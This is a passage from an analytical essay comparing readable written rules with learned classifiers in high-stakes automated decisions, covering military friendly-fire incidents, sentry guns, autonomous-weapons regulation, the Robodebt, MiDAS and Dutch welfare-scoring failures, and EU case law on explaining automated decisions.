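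Identification is also a problem on ships. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* describes a more recent case in which a US cruiser shot down a US fighter over the Red Sea in December 2024, and both aviators ejected.

### The Vincennes

In the best-known naval accident, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Unlike in the Patriot cases, where people trusted a system that was wrong, the ship's system had the main facts right and people misread them.

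The Vincennes's Aegis system had correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed away from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport in Iran. The airliner was transmitting a civilian identification code. But sailors in the command centre reported that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the captain had only a few minutes to decide. The ship fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

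The US Navy's investigation concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and attributed the error to stress and to the crew's tendency to fit new information to the attack they expected. The displays added to the difficulty because they did not directly show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so a sailor had to compare successive altitude readings during a battle.

A written rule that compared those readings automatically would have detected the climb, which contradicted the report of a diving attacker. It could not have settled whether to fire, because a military aircraft can also climb and transmit a civilian code. Putting a person between the system and the weapon prevents wrongful actions only when that person has enough time and either has useful information the system lacks or can interpret the system's information better.

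Hawley notes that specialists in human error had widely discussed the Vincennes, but that the documents on human factors in Patriot never mentioned it, although the two systems worked in similar ways. The lesson had been public for about 15 years before the Tornado's loss.

### Sentry guns

Sentry guns guard a strip of land rather than airspace. The two best known are South Korean models, and public descriptions of their firing decisions are much less detailed than those of Patriot's.

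Samsung Techwin developed the SGR-A1 in the 2000s for the border with North Korea. It combines a machine gun with cameras and software that detects people, and it can challenge an intruder aloud and listen for a password. Several press and academic accounts describe an automatic mode that can fire without an operator's command, but the company said in 2010 that the gun could only watch automatically and that a person had to decide whether to fire. The accounts may describe different versions or settings, or may confuse what the hardware could do with what the South Korean army allowed.

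The Super aEgis II, a turret with a heavy machine gun made by DoDAAM, has a clearer history. Its engineers told the BBC in 2015 that the original version could fire by itself, but that DoDAAM added safeguards at the request of customers who feared it might make a mistake. An operator now has to enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to fire. Another customer could presumably ask DoDAAM to remove these safeguards.

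If such a gun did fire by itself, its rule could be as simple as "anyone in this zone is hostile". This written rule is easy to understand, because a commander can draw the zone on a map and everyone can see where it ends. But before the gun can apply the rule, software must decide whether a shape in the camera's image is a person and work out where that person is standing. Engineers may program this detector by hand, for instance to look for warm, moving objects of a certain size, or train it on labelled pictures. Either way, most of the gate's technical errors will come from the detector.

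Even a very accurate detector would produce false alarms, because it checks so many images. A gun that checks one image a second examines about 31.5 million a year. If it misclassified an animal or a moving branch as a person in one image per million, it would produce about 32 false alarms a year. Requiring a detection to last for several seconds would remove many of these errors, much as an ICD's timer does, but it would not help if the detector kept misclassifying a deer that stood still for a minute.

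The gate's written rule can fail even when the detector works perfectly. A test of the detector would count a defecting North Korean soldier, a lost civilian or a South Korean soldier on the wrong path as a correct detection, because each is a person in the zone. The commander assumes in advance that anyone who enters is hostile, and that assumption holds only as long as fences, warnings and patrol schedules keep out people who aren't hostile. Patriot's criteria rested on a similar assumption, that anything descending towards a battery without replying was an enemy.

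### Rules on autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. According to UN guidance quoted in Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), an autonomous weapons system identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. This definition applies however the system recognises a target, so it covers both a Phalanx with hand-set speed limits and a drone with a neural network. But Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

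On 21 November 2026, the 128 countries in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Decisions require consensus, and the opponents included the US, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The countries instead gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument, and will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

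The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Patriot had operated under a similar requirement for "positive human control". In Hawley's experience, officials considered that requirement met if somebody was sitting at the controls.

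The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the requirement more specific in June 2026, in its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft would require autonomous weapons to:

- let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control;
- give operators adequate data for monitoring;
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target;
- work as expected in realistic tests against enemies who adapt.

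It would also ban the use of AI and autonomy in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not in choosing nuclear targets. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it was not trying to hold such weapons back. The office that would oversee the testing faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The Pentagon is expanding its use of autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials are working to set up a new command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

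The requirement to record the logic behind each choice would be easier to meet with written criteria than with a learned classifier. A system with written criteria can store the conditions that a target met, and an investigator can see at once that a missing IFF reply was one of them. With a learned classifier, an investigator could replay the decision but might still not find out what the score depended on.

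The draft would also create a central collection of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. With such records, the Army might have noticed before the deaths in 2003 that Patriot was briefly classifying friendly aircraft as missiles. Calculating how often a rule is right would also require a count of the friendly aircraft that it correctly did not classify as missiles.

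## Whether readable rules get checked and corrected: experiments, audits and court cases

The main argument for written rules is that people can find and fix mistakes in them. Patriot's criteria for recognising missiles were readable, but nobody narrowed them before they led a crew to kill two friendly airmen. A mistake gets fixed only if someone notices it and someone with the authority to correct it then acts. Experiments have tested whether people notice mistakes. The best evidence on whether anyone then acts comes from welfare systems that went wrong and from court cases.

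### Spotting a mistake in a readable model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing how a model works helps people catch its errors. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side with help from a formula that used either two features or eight. The two-feature version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants saw the formula, while others saw only the price it predicted. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so only the presentation differed.

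One test apartment was an invented one-bedroom home with three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 to the predicted price for the two extra bathrooms, far too much for a home of 726 square feet. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the formula corrected this price less than those who could not. The same thing happened in the second experiment, with 750 new people and prices closer to the US average. Seeing the short formula made people better at guessing its prices but not at spotting its errors.

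The researchers suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who could see the formula did no worse than the others. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants were warned that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. They corrected the price more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. A gate that requires a person's approval could likewise flag what is unusual about the case instead of displaying its whole rule.

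The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and they used only one kind of model. They were also judging single cases, not reviewing a rule. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues themselves saw from the formula's weights that it would overvalue bathrooms, so they invented an apartment with too many. Readability helped people who had time and were looking for failures, but not people working through one case after another, as most users of a permission gate do.

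### What it costs to publish a rule

Outsiders can check a rule only if they can see it, but seeing it also lets them exploit it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured this exploitation in a field experiment in Kenya. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, reports 1,557 participants. Participants installed an app that recorded their phone use, much as Kenyan lending apps do to set credit limits. In some weeks, they could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners. The app used a simple rule with three variables, and the researchers randomly varied how much participants knew about it.

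Disclosing the details made standard rules perform 23% worse. The researchers had fitted those rules to people's ordinary behaviour, and people changed their behaviour once they could earn money by doing so.

They also built rules that allowed for this. First they paid people to change one behaviour at a time, to find out how hard each was to fake. Text messages were easier to change than calls, and outgoing calls and messages were easier than incoming ones. The average length of calls was easier to change than how much their length varied. In the simplest form of their model, a person whose natural behaviour is *x* changes it to

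$$x^* = x + \frac{\beta}{c}$$

where *β* is the reward for each extra unit and *c* is the difficulty of faking it. Suppose a rule pays 2 shillings per text and *c* is 0.1. People will send 20 extra texts and gain 40 shillings without being any richer. If the rule pays 1 shilling, they will send 10 extra texts and gain 10 shillings, so halving the weight cuts the distortion to a quarter.

People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found the rules 2.5 times as easy to game as those at the 10th. Gaming therefore changes who comes out ahead, and designers can't correct for it by subtracting the same amount from everyone. The adjusted rules account for these differences and rely less on behaviour that is easy to fake. Disclosing the adjusted rules made them only 9.3% worse, although the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 18%.

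The experiment shows that secrecy is not the only defence against gaming. The adjusted rules were as readable as the standard ones, and a designer who expects people to game a rule can publish it with less loss of accuracy. The experiment does not show that these particular rules were good enough to use. Even before anyone gamed it, the three-variable rule for income explained only about 2% of the differences between people.

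### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a rule that anyone could check with a calculator. The Department of Human Services designed the scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits from as far back as 2010–11. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) explains that it relied heavily on income averaging. The system took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the averaged income was higher than the reported income in fortnights when the person had received benefits, the system calculated a debt.

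A simplified benefit, for example, pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and correctly receives $500 in each of the other 13 fortnights, or $6,500. The system averages her annual income of $26,000 to $1,000 a fortnight. At that income she would have been entitled to only $50 a fortnight, or $650 over the 13 fortnights. The system therefore bills her for the $5,850 difference, although she owes nothing.

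The arithmetic is correct, but it counts her as earning money while she was unemployed. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the later public inquiry, explained in The Conversation that the method works for people with stable earnings all year. It fails for many people with irregular work, particularly students, whose academic year does not match the tax year.

According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that oversight agencies held several inquiries and that a tribunal rejected averaging in many cases. But each tribunal decision settled only one person's debt, and the department could keep using the same method on everyone else.

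The scheme ran from July 2015 until November 2019, when the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income. The New Daily (2023) reports that the scheme was ruled unlawful in 2019. *Accountability and justice* estimates that by then the government had raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued some 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. If it raised these debts at a steady pace, about two-thirds came after 2016, by which time there was already loud criticism of the scheme.

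The inquiry called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", according to Prime Minister Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The government could refund money, but some of the harm was permanent. The inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency had a similar failure with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), introduced in 2013. The state was short of money, and the agency had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan (2024). MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' reports and sent the claimant questions when the two differed. It could then find the claimant guilty of fraud, even just for replying late, without any staff member looking at the case.

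Between late 2013 and mid-2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that when the state re-examined some of these cases, 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that at least 20,000 people were falsely accused.

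Reading the rules would not have revealed the whole problem with MiDAS. Records that the Detroit Free Press obtained under a freedom of information law pointed to a fault in importing data, so the system often accused people based on incomplete information. The bedside monitors that undercounted heartbeats failed in the same way, by applying a reasonable rule to bad readings.

Claimants had 30 days to appeal a finding, but many never received notice of it. After the deadline, the state could take up to four times the disputed amount from their wages or tax refunds, so an alleged overpayment of $3,000 could cost $12,000. Auditors found that only 8% of the fraud findings were upheld on appeal (Michigan Public, 2016). By April 2015, the appeals backlog had grown to more than 26,000 cases (FOX 17, 2016). In autumn 2015, the agency said that employees would start to double-check the system's findings.

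The agency could have found the problem much sooner without reading the code. If 93% of findings are wrong, a careful review of ten chosen at random has a 97% chance of finding at least eight wrong ones. The same check would work on a learned classifier.

### Rotterdam's model and Amsterdam's attempt at a fair one

In 2017, Rotterdam began using a learned model, which it built with the consulting firm Accenture, to help decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender and language skills (Lighthouse Reports, 2023), and had learned from 12,707 past investigations (PS News, 2023). It combined so many decision trees that nobody could work out how it reached its results by reading them.

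A high score led to an investigation, which could be just a request for bank statements or a home visit in which, according to Lighthouse Reports, investigators sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors in a person's paperwork sometimes led the city to cut or end benefits.

The city paused the model in 2021 after outside auditors objected that people could not tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its data risked biased results. The auditors could raise both objections without a readable model. Journalists later obtained the model, its code and its training data, then reconstructed and tested the system. They found that it discriminated by ethnicity and gender, the Rainforest Journalism Fund reports. With a written points system, they could have seen directly how many points each characteristic added.

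The investigation also depended on luck. Feathers (2023) reports in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that Rotterdam officials accidentally sent reporters key information, and that most cities disclose far less. But even a list of a model's inputs can be useful. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that people could have identified the biases before the launch by examining the model's categories in light of the history of Dutch welfare. This is easier to argue in hindsight, but using language skills as an input to a fraud model does raise questions.

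Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with a system called Smart Check. It used an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each factor, much like the model in which doctors found the misleading asthma effect. According to Lighthouse Reports, none of its 15 inputs explicitly referred to gender or racial background. The model flagged applications for investigation but did not automatically reject them.

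Amsterdam revised its welfare model after tests revealed bias. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* reports that the first version wrongly singled out migrants and men, while the revised version wrongly singled out Dutch nationals and women. The city gave up the model after some bias remained in a trial on real applications. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register gives September 2023 as the end date.

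Although Amsterdam's officials could read every curve in the model, they could not work out from the curves how often it would wrongly flag women, because that depends on who applies and what investigators find. The city learned the rate by running a pilot and counting the results for each group.

### Who could stop each system

| System | Type of gate | Period | People affected | What stopped or changed it |
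|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Written rule | July 2015 to November 2019 | About 433,000 with illegitimate debts | A court case |
| MiDAS | Written rules | Late 2013 to 2015 without routine human review | At least 20,000 falsely accused | The agency, after appeals and criticism |
| Rotterdam | Learned, hard to read | 2017 to 2021 | About 30,000 scored; number wrongly investigated unknown | The city, after an outside audit |
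| Smart Check | Learned, readable | Pilot ended in 2023 | Applicants in the pilot | The city, after measuring results |

The most readable rule in this table stayed in use the longest after people publicly identified its flaw. But four failures cannot establish a general pattern, because rules that people fix promptly rarely cause a scandal. The manufacturer whose defibrillator gave a woman six needless shocks found the fault in the logic and changed its newer devices. It had the stored recordings, controlled the design and had good reasons to act.

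Robodebt's critics had the evidence but did not control the scheme. The tribunal could cancel a debt, but only the government could stop the whole system, and to do so it would have had to admit a very expensive mistake. Amsterdam had set up its pilot as a test, so it expected that it might have to stop.

Michigan could have waited to collect until a claimant had received notice and a hearing. Waiting would have delayed repayment in the few valid cases but spared the many people whose cases were wrong. A defibrillator, however, shocks too quickly for anyone to appeal. For systems that fast, people have to find errors before use or in the records of earlier patients.

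Those records have to cover outcomes as well as decisions. A log of 53,633 fraud findings can look like success if no one checks how many were right. Appeals provide some of this information, but only about people who learn of the decision and contest it. Random checks also cover people who don't appeal.

### The right to an explanation in EU law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people some of these protections. It generally bans fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It allows them if a contract requires them, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises them with suitable safeguards. The person must then be able to have a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision. Article 22 does not require suspending the decision during the challenge.

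In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor rating from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that lenders made the actual decisions, but a German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case.

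Otherwise, the lender would have had a duty to give her an explanation without having the information to do so, and SCHUFA, which had the information, would have had no duty to provide it. The ruling also makes it harder to avoid the law by adding a human reviewer who nearly always follows the score.

The second case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman in Austria a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain personal data "equal weighting". But the score and other information it gave her suggested her credit was very good.

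In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a woman had a right to know the procedure and principles a firm had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed list of every step is sufficient, because an ordinary person could not follow them. A system's complexity does not excuse a firm from explaining it. It may be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

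The law therefore does not automatically permit readable rules or prohibit opaque classifiers. A company can run a classifier again with a different income or address and report how the result changes, but that covers only the changes the company chose to test. In the case of Robodebt, stating the principle plainly ("we divided your yearly income by 26") would have exposed the error at once.

Checking whether an explanation is true is harder. An expert in the Austrian case thought the woman would need the formula, her value for each factor and a list of scores calculated with the same method over the surrounding year. Such a list contains other people's data, and the firm considered its method a trade secret. The court ruled that a company must hand disputed material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. A national law cannot rule out access to all trade secrets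 in advance.

Even a successful challenge can take years. An Austrian court found in the woman's favour in October 2019, but enforcement was still before a court in Vienna when the EU ruling came in February 2025.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on high-risk systems, including record-keeping and human oversight, but most of these duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in credit assessment. Systems built into regulated products have until 2028. The amendment also widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), which could help a city repeat the kind of test Amsterdam ran.

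The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A scheme like Robodebt would probably fall outside the Act, though the GDPR's limits on automated decisions would still apply. The exclusion is hard to justify by risk alone, given how much harm Robodebt's simple arithmetic caused.

### Proving who is liable

Defenders of written rules can reply with good reason that Robodebt's rule at least made it possible to prove what had gone wrong. Every averaged debt rested on the same false assumption, so once averaging was found unlawful, the argument applied to all of them. The government could identify the affected debts and reduce them to zero, and in 2020 it reached a A$1.2 billion settlement with the victims. In Rotterdam, by contrast, people could not tell whether the model had flagged them, and a high score could result from any combination of 315 inputs.

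The readable rule was only one reason Robodebt's victims could prove their case. They also had payslips that contradicted the averages and a law that set out their entitlement. Michigan's system also used written rules, but the people accused waited almost nine years for a settlement. Rotterdam's model was hard to read, yet journalists could show that it discriminated once they had the model and its data.

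Liability also comes after the harm, so it protects later victims only if the prospect of paying changes what operators do. That prospect did not quickly stop the Australian government, which kept Robodebt running for almost three years after heavy criticism in 2016.

The law can also make operators compensate victims even if nobody proves how a gate reached its decision. The UK's refund rules for payment scams work roughly this way, since banks owe most victims a refund whether they use written rules, a classifier or both. A similar rule for other irreversible actions would give operators a reason to look for faults before a victim sued, and a readable gate would make those faults easier to trace.
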